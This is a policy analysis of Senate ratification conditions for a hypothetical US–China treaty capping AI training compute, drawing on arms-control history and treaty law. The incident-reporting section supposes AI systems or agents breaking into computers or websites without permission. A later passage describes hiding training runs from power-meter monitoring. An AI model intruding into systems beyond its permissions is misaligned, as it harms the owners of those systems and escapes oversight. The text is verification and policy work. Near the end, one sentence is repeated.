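Criminal law may be a better deterrent for officials below the President. Lying in a document that the law requires someone to submit to Congress is a federal crime. A later administration could prosecute the official after the President who wanted the false certificate had left office, though it would usually have to bring charges within five years of the lie. Prosecutors would have to prove that the official knew the statement was false, which is easier for "inspectors visited all 40 declared sites" than for "China is making a significant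 effort". It is also unclear whether a certificate required only by a Senate resolution counts as required by law, but Congress could settle that by putting the requirement in a statute.

### Leaving a treaty that the Senate approved

All these consequences depend on the United States remaining in the agreement. A President who finds a condition inconvenient may be able to withdraw instead of complying, and the courts have never settled whether Congress can stop him.

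In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), members of Congress challenged the President's withdrawal from the Taiwan defence treaty. An appeals court upheld his power to withdraw, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside without deciding the issue. Four justices thought it was a political question. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a body had not opposed the President. On his reasoning, if a President withdrew in defiance of a statute, a court might have to decide the issue.

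This happened in 2020, though no court ruled on it. The Open Skies Treaty let 34 countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, and a member had to give six months' notice before leaving. In 2019 the House considered blocking money for a withdrawal unless two cabinet secretaries certified either that Russia was in serious breach and the other members agreed, or that leaving was in the national interest and the other members had been consulted. Congress passed a weaker requirement that the secretaries notify it 120 days before the United States gave notice to the other members.

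Trump's secretaries informed Congress on 22 May 2020 that the United States was giving notice immediately. The chairmen of two House committees called this a "direct violation" of the law, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The Justice Department had already advised the White House that the waiting period was unconstitutional. Its Office of Legal Counsel set out the reasons that September in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

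The Office reasoned that the Constitution gives the President alone the power to carry out treaties and to speak to foreign governments, and that using a treaty's withdrawal clause is part of both. Congress can regulate trade or change domestic law in ways that affect a treaty, but it cannot delay the President's message to another government. The Office also argued that Congress had never kept a treaty in force by overriding a President who wanted to leave it.

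The history is more mixed than this suggests. The opinion records that presidents complied when Congress directed them to end parts of treaties in 1883 and 1915, but that Presidents Hayes and Wilson refused similar directions. The Office found no earlier law that prohibited or delayed a withdrawal, but this may be only because Congress had never tried to pass one. The Office also advises the executive branch, which gains from a broad reading of the President's powers.

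If Trump had waited the 120 days, Joe Biden might have been able to cancel the withdrawal. Trump could not have given notice until 19 September, and the United States would have remained a member until at least 19 March 2021, two months after Biden took office. Instead it left in November. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020) reports that Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator, proposed stopping the treaty's clock just before the withdrawal took effect so that Biden could cancel it. The other members did not do so. Biden might not have cancelled it anyway, since his administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin.

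On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved without opposition. He ordered withdrawal from dozens of other agreements and bodies at the same time. According to a United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026), the formal withdrawal came on 27 February and takes effect a year later, so the United States is still a party in December 2026.

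Volcovici (2026), in *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions*, reported that an environmental group was considering a lawsuit. The group argues that the President needs the Senate's consent to leave the climate convention because he needed that consent to join. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* describes the mainstream view as being that he may withdraw without that consent if international law permits it and neither a statute nor the Senate's resolution has limited his power to do so. No such limit applied to the climate convention.

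That view appears to leave room for a Senate condition on withdrawal, but the Justice Department has long disagreed. In 1979 senators considered approving SALT II on condition that the President could end it only with the Senate's approval. The department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that this condition would be unconstitutional whether it took the form of a reservation, a Senate resolution or a law passed by both houses. The Senate dropped the idea and never approved the treaty, so nobody tested whether such a condition would be valid.

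The law that bars a President from leaving NATO on his own may provide the first real test. It "appears to be the first statute" of its kind, according to a Congressional Research Service report quoted in The Week's *Trump probably can't quit NATO but he can wreck it*. Trump told reporters in April 2026 that he was "absolutely" considering leaving, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). He had not left by October. The statute may have discouraged him, or he may have been trying to pressure allies.

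Some members of Congress want more protection against withdrawal from NATO. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) describes a bill introduced in September that would end any action to withdraw after 30 days unless Congress approved it. This default is better than the Iran act's because a President who wanted to leave would have to win a vote. The bill would still face the constitutional objection that the Justice Department raised in 2020.

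A President can also stop carrying out a treaty without formally withdrawing from it. Just Security notes that in 2025 the United States skipped the climate convention's main meetings and failed to submit a mandatory report on its emissions. Under an AI treaty, a President might leave American inspectors' posts vacant or delay visas for Chinese inspectors. A certificate would help because he would have to tell Congress every few months whether the United States was meeting its own obligations.

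### How much notice an AI treaty should require

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving a treaty that caps training compute. He imagines that a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and begins building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to respond before that country overtakes them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he proposes a notice period no longer than that. He adds that this is fairly short by past standards, since only 28 percent of 86 sampled agreements had shorter periods.

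A four-month notice period is harder to justify if the main worry is that the United States or China will leave. Both already have large data centres and would not need to build one first. A departing government could use the notice period to reserve chips and prepare data, then start a prohibited training run the day the notice expired. The other side would have the same four months to prepare its own run, which would limit the departing government's advantage but also restart the race. The treaty should at least keep inspectors in place until the notice expires.

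A four-month notice period would be long enough for Congress to act if it had prepared in advance. The 60 days that the Iran act allowed for introducing a sanctions bill would fit within that period. A yearly certificate could come too late, because the United States could give notice in February and leave in June, before the next certificate was due. A 90-day cycle would guarantee at least one certificate during the notice period, and senators could use it to ask whether the President's reasons for leaving were true.

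Finke combines the notice period with a five-year term, during which a new international body would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they might extend the treaty for two years or end it. He would allow withdrawal only in "extraordinary circumstances", but similar wording in earlier treaties has rarely restrained anyone. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. The Office of Legal Counsel advised on SALT II that the President alone decides whether such circumstances exist, so a Senate condition requiring him to certify them would add little.

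Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up. Under the Vienna Convention, members generally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause unless they all agree, or unless the treaty's nature or the negotiators' intentions imply a right to leave. Omitting the clause would also weaken the President's domestic position, because the mainstream view supports only withdrawals that international law allows, though the Justice Department claims that the President may even put the United States in breach of a treaty. Senators would probably hesitate to approve a treaty with no way out, and Finke warns that a state with no lawful exit is more likely to cheat.

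Senate conditions alone therefore cannot reliably keep a President in an AI treaty. They can make him explain himself, and a statute can keep the domestic limits on companies in force after he withdraws. Drafters should put the notice period in the treaty itself, because a President is more likely to respect it there. When the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, the Justice Department objected to the 120 days' notice that Congress had added but accepted the six months that the treaty required, and Trump waited the full six months.

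## Writing conditions the other state can accept

Putting a notice period in the treaty itself requires China's agreement. Senators can impose many other conditions without asking China, but China could refuse any that changed what it got from the treaty. A drafter therefore needs to know which conditions need China's agreement and how likely China is to give it.

### Inward and outward conditions

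An inward condition binds only the government whose legislature imposes it. If the Senate required the President to ask Congress for money to pay inspectors, China would lose nothing. An outward condition changes what the other state receives, or delays ratification until the other state does something. If the Senate barred Chinese inspectors from every data centre with a defence contract, China would get fewer inspections than it had negotiated.

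A condition can appear to bind only the ratifying state's own government and still affect the other parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, and the US Senate wrote its ban on sending samples to foreign laboratories as a promise by the President. The ban still limited what inspectors could do with American samples.

The Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) reproduces guidance from the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under this guidance, a government can say how it will carry out a treaty at home without making a reservation, as long as its obligations to other governments stay the same. But if it says it will meet an obligation in a way that differs from the treaty's but that it considers equivalent, that is a reservation. Suppose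 an AI treaty gave inspectors access to a data centre's logs, and the Senate consented on the condition that they see only summaries from an American laboratory. The United States might think the summaries just as good, but China would be entitled to object.

### Reservations to treaties with many parties and with two

Under the Vienna Convention, a state may make a reservation when it joins a treaty unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states normally count as accepting a reservation if they do not object within twelve months. A reservation also applies reciprocally, so if the United States excluded its military data centres from a global AI treaty, any country that accepted the reservation could keep American inspectors out of its own military data centres.

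A state that objects to another state's reservation can usually still apply the rest of the treaty with that state. But if only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each joined on the understanding that all would apply the whole of it, every party must accept the reservation. This stricter rule would probably apply to a training cap among the few states with the most advanced AI.

In a treaty between two states, a so-called reservation "amounts to a new proposal reopening the negotiations" (International Law Commission, 1999). If the other state agrees, the changed treaty can take effect, and if it refuses, there is no treaty.

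The United States makes such offers unusually often. The commission cited a count of 115 bilateral treaties to which the Senate attached conditions between 1795 and 1990. Of the governments that replied when the commission asked whether they made reservations to bilateral treaties, only the United States said yes. Its treaty partners have sometimes made counteroffers or refused, and China could do either with an AI treaty. Napoleon accepted the Senate's change to an 1800 treaty with France but added a condition of his own, which the Senate accepted. Britain rejected the Senate's changes to a 1900 treaty about a canal in Central America, and the two governments had to negotiate another.

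### How START II failed

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each country's long-range nuclear warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 and banned land-based missiles that carry more than one warhead. The US Senate consented to ratification on 26 January 1996 (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 2000, *START II Nears Ratification, Implementation Still at Risk*).

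The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, took four more years to approve the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* describes its objections. Missiles with several warheads were the core of Russia's arsenal, and Russia could not afford to replace them with hundreds of new single-warhead missiles. Many deputies also refused to approve it until the government presented a plan to pay for its nuclear forces, much as American senators later did with New START.

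In September 1997 the two governments signed a protocol that moved START II's deadline for eliminating weapons from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. On the same day they signed the agreement on succession to the ABM Treaty, which Clinton had already promised to submit to the Senate, and others clarifying which missile defences that treaty restricted. The Duma still postponed its votes on START II, twice after American air strikes, on Iraq and then on Yugoslavia.

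Vladimir Putin finally won the Duma's approval on 14 April 2000, by 288 votes to 131. Many provisions of the ratification law, which FAS's *START II* (2000) reproduces, were inward. The government had to fund Russia's nuclear forces and, once the treaty was in force, report to parliament by 1 October each year. Two provisions were outward:

- Article 2 gave Russia the right to leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.
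- Article 9 barred Russia from exchanging instruments of ratification until the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and the ABM agreements.

The Senate's 1997 condition gave senators a chance to reject the agreement on successors. Article 9, the Duma's condition, then made START II depend on the Senate approving that agreement. Clinton expected to lose the vote and never sought it.

The Duma risked little by setting a condition that the Senate would probably not meet. The Jamestown Foundation called Senate approval "questionable at best" but thought the Duma's vote looked good for Russia in several respects. Russia would get the limits on missile defence it wanted if the Senate approved the agreements, and could blame Washington if it did not.

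The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. Bellona (2002) reported that some Russian officials blamed Washington for failing to complete ratification and for abandoning the ABM Treaty. The Moscow Treaty, which the two presidents had signed that May, set lower limits on warheads, so some of the planned cuts were preserved. But Russia kept the multiple-warhead land-based missiles that START II would have banned.

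### How Ukraine won concessions

Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, set more demanding conditions and got some of what it asked for. The breakup of the Soviet Union left 176 long-range missiles in Ukraine. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine joined Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan in taking over Soviet obligations under START I, the 1991 predecessor to START II. Article V committed Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. START I could not take effect until all four states had exchanged instruments of ratification with the United States, as the journal Russia in Global Affairs explains.

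On 18 November 1993 the Rada approved START I in a resolution with thirteen points. The Supreme Rada of Ukraine (1993) rejected Article V, claimed the warheads as state property, and refused to exchange instruments of ratification until the conditions in six of the points were met. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the Rada ignored an appeal from Ukraine's president to apply the treaty to all 1,240 warheads on the missiles. The Government of the Russian Federation (1993) called the resolution a "gross violation" of Ukraine's obligations.

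On 14 January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed the Trilateral Statement, which answered several of the Rada's demands.

| What the Rada demanded | What Ukraine received |
|---|---|
| To give up only 36 percent of the launchers and 42 percent of the warheads | Nothing; it agreed to give up all of them |
| Compensation for the material in the warheads | Fuel from Russia for its nuclear power stations |
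| Foreign money for dismantling weapons | At least $175 million from the United States |
| Binding promises not to attack it or put economic pressure on it | Political assurances, with no means of enforcement |

On 3 February 1994 the Rada lifted its restriction on Article V and told the government to exchange instruments. FAS (1996) records that the Rada rescinded its conditions, but the Rada's resolution, in a United Nations document, says that recent steps helped to fulfil them. This wording let deputies present the outcome as a success. *Ukraine accedes (finally) to NPT; opens way to START reductions* reports that the Rada voted 301 to 8 in November to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. START I took effect on 5 December.

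The biggest difference from START II was who had to meet the conditions. Clinton and Yeltsin could offer Ukraine aid, fuel and political assurances without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but only the Senate could meet the Duma's conditions. Negotiators could also meet some of the Rada's demands without meeting all of them. The Duma wanted the Senate to vote on agreements that many senators opposed outright, and a bigger aid package would not have changed those senators' minds.

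Washington also wanted START I more than it later wanted START II. Without START I, Ukraine might have become a permanent nuclear power, and START II could not have gone ahead. In 2000 START I's limits were still in force, and many senators thought the freedom to build missile defences was worth more than START II.

It is hard to say how much the Rada's conditions themselves achieved, because negotiators had already been discussing compensation for months. An account on the website Derechos describes a September 1993 deal between Russia and Ukraine that collapsed almost immediately. Ukraine also badly needed foreign money, which gave the Rada a reason to settle.

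Ukraine received the fuel and the money, but Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded in 2022. An outward condition in an AI treaty would be much safer if it required something the other state could do before ratification, such as opening its first data centres to inspectors, rather than a promise of future good behaviour.

### Rival readings of New START

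Russia's 2011 law on New START conflicted with the Senate's resolution, but the treaty took effect anyway. The Senate had required the American instrument of ratification to state that New START placed no limits on missile defence, apart from a ban on converting launchers, and that the preamble's language on missile defence was not binding. Spring, Groves and Cohen (2011), in *New START*, pointed out that the Duma's draft law declared the preamble to be of "indisputable significance". They urged Barack Obama not to exchange instruments if Russia's contained the Duma's language.

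The Duma approved the law on 25 January (Kramnik, 2011, *START III*), and the governments exchanged instruments eleven days later. Neither legislature had made the exchange depend on the other side accepting its reading. The dispute was also largely about weapons that neither country had yet deployed, so both could carry out the treaty while disagreeing about it. Spring and colleagues feared that if the United States improved its missile defences, Russia would accuse it of a serious breach. Russia objected to those defences for years but did not leave New START over them.

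The United States and China could similarly disagree about whether a training cap covered a kind of computer nobody had built, but they would need to agree on whether it counted further training of finished models, because inspectors would face that question almost immediately.

### How a demanding legislature affects the bargain

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each must also win approval at home. A government's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would get that approval. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

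A small win-set can help a negotiator because he can truthfully say that his legislature would reject anything less. During talks on the Panama Canal, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. But if the win-set is too small, no agreement is possible.

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many data centre inspections a year each will accept, and the United States wants more than China does. China's leaders would accept at most 60. If senators would approve a treaty with as few as 20, any number from 20 to 60 is possible, and negotiators who split the difference would settle on 40. If senators insisted on at least 50, the same method would give 55, but if they insisted on at least 70, there would be no treaty.

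But senators would not know China's limit. Under the table's assumptions, that limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80, and negotiators still split the difference whenever a deal is possible.

| Fewest inspections senators would accept | Chance of a treaty | Average inspections if there is a treaty | Average if no treaty counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
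| 60 | 50% | 65 | 32.5 |
| 70 | 25% | 72.5 | 18 |

Senators do best here by insisting on 40 inspections, the lowest limit China might have. If they ask for more, they get more inspections when China accepts, but China refuses the treaty too often for this to be worthwhile.

A President can use the Senate's demands as leverage only if senators make them before he signs. If they add an outward condition afterwards, he has to go back and ask China for more, when it may already have made its best offer.

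Humphreys argues in *Strategic Ratification* that models based on Putnam's idea can underestimate a legislature's influence. These models assume that a legislature compares each treaty only with having no treaty, so one that prefers any treaty to none has no effect. In Humphreys's model, legislators can reject an acceptable treaty because they expect a better one later. This usually helps their negotiator, except when negotiators are very impatient and the subject is hard to divide.

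Both exceptions could apply to AI. Companies would keep training more capable models while the Senate held out, and some questions, such as whether to ban a method of training, may not allow a compromise. The model also assumes that everyone prefers any agreement to none. The senators who wanted to end the ABM Treaty did not, and senators who think the United States can win an AI race may not either.

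### How China ratifies treaties

China's constitution gives the power to ratify treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that usually meets every two months. Under a 1990 law, the Foreign Ministry, often together with the ministry responsible for the subject, sends a treaty to the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council reviews it and asks the Standing Committee to approve ratification, which requires a majority of all its members.

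The law requires a Standing Committee vote for several kinds of treaty, including those that conflict with Chinese law and those that the parties have agreed must be ratified. American negotiators could therefore ensure a vote by writing a ratification clause into an AI treaty. The committee can add its own statements when it ratifies a treaty. When it ratified the international covenant on economic and social rights in 2001, it declared that China would apply the article on trade unions consistently with Chinese law.

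The vote itself would reveal little, because Communist Party leaders decide on important treaties beforehand. The Standing Committee appears never to have voted down a treaty they supported. When leaders have doubts, they can leave a treaty unratified. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and still has not ratified it.

China's negotiators could face opposition at home, even though they could not plausibly warn that the Standing Committee might rebel. Putnam's definition of ratification covers everyone whose approval an agreement needs, and he cites the Japanese military's role in approving a 1930 naval treaty. For an AI treaty, China's leaders would probably need the cooperation of the armed forces and the security services. An American negotiator would find it hard to tell whether Chinese generals really opposed inspections or the Chinese negotiator was bluffing.

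Outsiders would also learn less from a certificate to the Standing Committee than from one to the Senate. An American President can shade the truth, as Reagan did in his certificates on Pakistan, but senators from the other party can question his officials and publicise a dispute. A Chinese minister would report to people who would not openly contradict the leaders he served.

His certificate would be better evidence of what those leaders had decided. If they had him declare publicly that no Chinese company was training above the cap, provincial officials would know that helping a company exceed it meant defying Beijing. This could deter officials who might otherwise help, since local governments in China compete to attract AI companies. But the declaration would not help if the leaders themselves had approved a secret training run.

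The Senate would therefore gain little by insisting that China copy the American procedure. It would learn more if Chinese officials gave their statements directly to American inspectors, along with the records needed to check them.

### Substitutes for outward conditions

Matching declarations can sometimes replace a change to the treaty. In 1997 senators worried that the Flank Document might let Russia keep troops in neighbouring countries without their consent. The Senate required a joint statement from the United States and fifteen allies that the document gave no country such a right. The White House (1997) certified on 15 May, one day after the Senate's vote, that the allies had issued it. Officials had almost certainly prepared the statement in advance.

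Russia did not have to sign that statement, whereas China would have to join a declaration on AI. China might find this easier than accepting an American condition if the declaration applied equally to both countries. Each government could declare, in identical words, that the cap covered training spread across several sites. Under International Law Commission guidance, an interpretation of a bilateral treaty becomes authoritative if one party states it and the other accepts it.

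A joint technical commission could deal with questions that nobody can answer when the treaty is signed. New START had such a commission, and one for AI could decide how to count computing on new types of chip. Senators would then have less reason to demand certified answers before ratification. But a commission needs both governments to cooperate, and Russia postponed a meeting of New START's commission when relations worsened. An AI treaty should therefore specify which counting rule applies until the commission agrees on another.

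Senators may also fear that a commission would change American obligations without their consent. They could limit the commission to technical definitions and require the President to consult them before it adopts a new definition. This would be an inward condition, so China would have no grounds to reject it, though it would slow the commission down.

### How Beijing might read American conditions

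Conditions could reassure China that the United States would keep its promises. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, when a government chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, when its leader cannot get the promise approved at home. China has reason to worry about both. If the Senate required the President to submit an inspection law and to certify each year that American data centres had admitted Chinese inspectors, China would know that senators expected the treaty to work. It could also compare the President's public certification with its own inspectors' experience.

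But Beijing could also see conditions as preparation for leaving. Each time a certificate is due, a President can announce that the agreement no longer serves American interests, as Trump did with the Iran deal. Russia's law ratifying START II also left room for withdrawal. Besides grounds related to the ABM Treaty, it listed economic difficulties and other countries' military decisions among the events that could justify leaving. A government reading such a list would reasonably expect the other to cite one of these events whenever it wanted to withdraw.

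The more convincing reading depends mainly on what the President has to certify. A certificate that the United States has funded its inspectors and opened its data centres gives China something useful. One that requires his opinion of the treaty, as the Iran certificate did, looks more like a way out of the treaty.

American negotiators could also show Beijing the draft conditions before signing the treaty and ask which ones it would treat as changing the deal. Chinese officials might exaggerate their objections to get concessions, but the Senate would at least know about them before it voted.

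## A worked set of conditions for a US–China limit on AI training

Chinese officials could comment on draft conditions only after someone had written them. The five conditions below are for an imaginary agreement in which the United States and China cap the computing power that developers may use to train an AI model. Neither government is publicly negotiating such an agreement. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the Chinese account of the November meeting in Shenzhen said both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI. But Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports only days before the meeting. The two governments still disagree about AI chips and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

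### The agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty of fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence because it thinks present methods could lead to human extinction. Their draft would:

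- ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations
- ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations
- require approval in advance for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations
- put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared site that inspectors can visit
- make each government submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days.

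This ceiling would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A treaty this strict would stop almost all frontier training, and 67 senators would be very unlikely to vote for it now. The worked example therefore multiplies the training limits by 100, banning runs above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report them.

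A higher cap also means that fewer clusters need to be registered. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take about 1,600. In the example, clusters of 1,000 chips or more must be registered. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

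They would also think a cap of 10²⁶ much too high, since nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. They chose a low number to leave a margin for error, but that number is uncertain too. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits and describes such figures as guesses.

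The example changes the draft in four other ways. Scher and colleagues put the treaty under an Executive Council of the United States and China, which must agree before anyone inspects a suspected site. China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centre. The version on the book's website avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council decide, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let other countries outvote it. In the example, each government can order inspections of suspected sites in the other's territory without the council's consent, up to the original draft's limit of 20 a year.

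The council could also amend the treaty, so a President's representative could raise the cap with China's agreement but without a vote in Congress. The example instead requires new legislative approval in both countries to raise the cap. It leaves out the ban on AI research because officials could not honestly certify that nobody had broken it. It keeps the draft's requirement of twelve months' notice of withdrawal but doesn't require a withdrawing country to remove or disable its AI chips, because senators would be very unlikely to accept that duty.

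None of the fifteen articles explains how a legislature would approve the treaty or what officials would have to certify to it.

### The text of the five conditions

The Senate would put these conditions in its resolution of ratification. The treaty is open to other countries, so each government deposits its instrument of ratification.

1. Law. The President shall not deposit the instrument until a law is in force that makes companies register their chips and report large training runs, lets inspectors enter declared sites, punishes training above the cap, and contains the penalty in condition 5.
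2. Detection. Before deposit, the Director of National Intelligence shall tell Congress how likely the United States is to detect 30,000 undeclared chips in China, at one site or at several, and a run above the cap at a declared site. He shall state how many days detection would take and attach any agency's dissent.
3. Certificate. Every 90 days, starting 30 days after the first register is due, the Director shall certify, or explain why he cannot, that China submitted its register, that it admitted inspectors to every site they asked to visit, and that American agencies have no evidence of a run above the cap. The head of CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, shall do the same for the United States. A technical annex shall list the sites visited, the chips counted, the records searched and any dissents. The President shall forward everything unchanged.
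4. Incidents. The President shall report to Congress within seven days of learning of a run above the cap, the disappearance of 1,000 or more registered chips, a refused inspection, or a break-in by an AI system to computers in the other country.
5. Default. If the Director finds that China exceeded the cap, refused an inspection or cannot account for 1,000 registered chips, the United States shall approve no new sales of AI chips to China until he certifies that the failure has ended. The cap and the inspections continue. The President may waive this penalty once, for 60 days, with written reasons. If he does not forward a certificate on time, the officials who signed it shall brief Congress themselves.

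The table sets out what each condition is for and what it costs.

| Condition | Failure it guards against | Time | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The United States joins but cannot make its companies comply | Eighteen months to three years, judging by the chemical and nuclear inspection laws; much less if Congress passes it with the treaty | A House majority and usually 60 senators, as well as two-thirds of the Senate for the treaty |
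| Detection | Senators approve a treaty without knowing how well anyone can monitor it | Perhaps a few months of analysis, which can overlap with the negotiations | None directly, but a low figure could lose some |
| Certificate | Congress hears about a violation long after it happened | None before ratification, then four sets of reports a year | None |
| Incidents | Officials hold back bad news until the next certificate | None before ratification | None, if the law already makes companies report |
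| Default | A violation has no consequence | Extra negotiation with China | None, if the law already contains the penalty |

The incident condition depends on companies reporting incidents to the government. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, sees the same need for the planned US–China channel. He thinks both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggested one trigger could be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The condition uses Triolo's lower threshold because officials can confirm a break-in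 sooner than they can assess the harm it did.

The President gets seven days to report so that the report can include China's explanation. The draft treaty requires a government to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

The penalty works only if China has chip purchases to lose. Treasury Secretary Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff. The draft treaty would make it easier for China to buy chips, because it presumes approval for sales between members. It also seems to let the United States lawfully suspend those sales, since each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, including its approval of chip transfers.

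But China would have the same veto. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so Beijing could use it to stop American companies from importing them. A senator would be right to vote against the treaty for that reason alone. The example replaces the veto over chip transfers with a clause that lets each government suspend its own sales to the other after a finding of default. China would have to accept this clause during the negotiations.

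### How often Congress needs a certificate

The three calculations that follow are illustrative. They use round numbers to show what the answer depends on, and they are not forecasts.

Suppose that AI capability, measured for example by the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months. Over *t* months it grows by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t/4)

Capability would grow eightfold between annual certificates and about 1.7-fold between certificates 90 days apart. The Director needs time to check the register, so his certificate comes 30 days after the register is due. Just before the next certificate arrives, the newest register he has checked is 120 days old, and capability has almost doubled since China submitted it.

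An effective cap would slow this growth because developers could no longer make their training runs bigger, though they could still improve their methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this were the only source of progress, the same amount of computing would achieve three times as much after a year, but only about 1.3 times as much after 90 days. Annual certificates look less risky on that assumption, but the stronger reason for requiring them every 90 days is the time it takes to complete a forbidden training run.

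### What 50,000 missing chips could do

Suppose China should register one million AI chips and leaves out 5 percent of them. If each of the 50,000 missing chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, the time they need to reach the cap is:

10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

The chips would pass the lower limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip. At that rate, the same chips would need about 23 days to reach 10²⁶ and less than six hours to reach 10²⁴. In every case, a developer could start and finish the run between two certificates.

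Fifty thousand is a modest number. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of them traced to the companies that owned them. Hundreds of thousands of the rest, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

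The calculation also shows how many hidden chips senators should worry about. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, about 32,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is why the detection condition uses a figure of 30,000. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. They would probably find 30,000 chips in one building. But a government could spread those chips over seven sites with fewer than 5,000 each, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts. The Director must therefore give one probability of detection for a single large site and another for several small ones.

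A cap of 10²⁴ would be far harder to monitor this way, because about 320 hidden chips, too few for satellites to find reliably, could break it in 90 days. The higher cap allows more dangerous models, but American officials could give a more useful assessment of whether China was complying.

The number of days matters as much as the probability. An 80 percent chance of finding the chips within 30 days would give the United States time to object before the run ended, but the same chance of finding them within a year would not. Researchers can already state results in this form for declared sites. For example, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test in which a power meter missed the best-hidden runs about one time in seven after a day. Hiding a run that well required 93 percent more computing to get the same result.

 

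Hiding a run that well also required 93 percent more computing to get the same result.

### How much a certificate should reassure senators

Suppose China has a 10 percent chance of violating the treaty in any 90-day period. Suppose also that American agencies detect 60 percent of violations and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the periods when China is complying. In 2,000 such periods, China would violate the treaty in 200 and comply in 1,800. The agencies would raise 120 correct alarms and 90 false ones.

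| What the Director does | Certificates he signs | Certificates that miss a violation | Chance of a violation despite a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to certify after every alarm | 1,790 | 80 | 4.5% |
| Ignores half of all alarms | 1,895 | 140 | 7.4% |
| Always certifies | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |

A certificate from a candid Director should lower senators' estimate of the chance of a violation by more than half. If the Director always signs, the certificate gives them no reason to change their estimate, however good the intelligence behind it. If the agencies caught 90 percent of violations and he refused to certify whenever they raised an alarm, senators could put the chance of a violation at about 1 percent once he certified.

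The same numbers are an argument against severe penalties. Of the 210 alarms, 90 are false, so China would be complying in 43 percent of the cases in which a candid Director refused to certify. The default condition therefore requires a finding that China broke a specific rule. An alarm alone does not stop chip sales, but it gives the United States a reason to order one of its 20 inspections, and the draft treaty would require China to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

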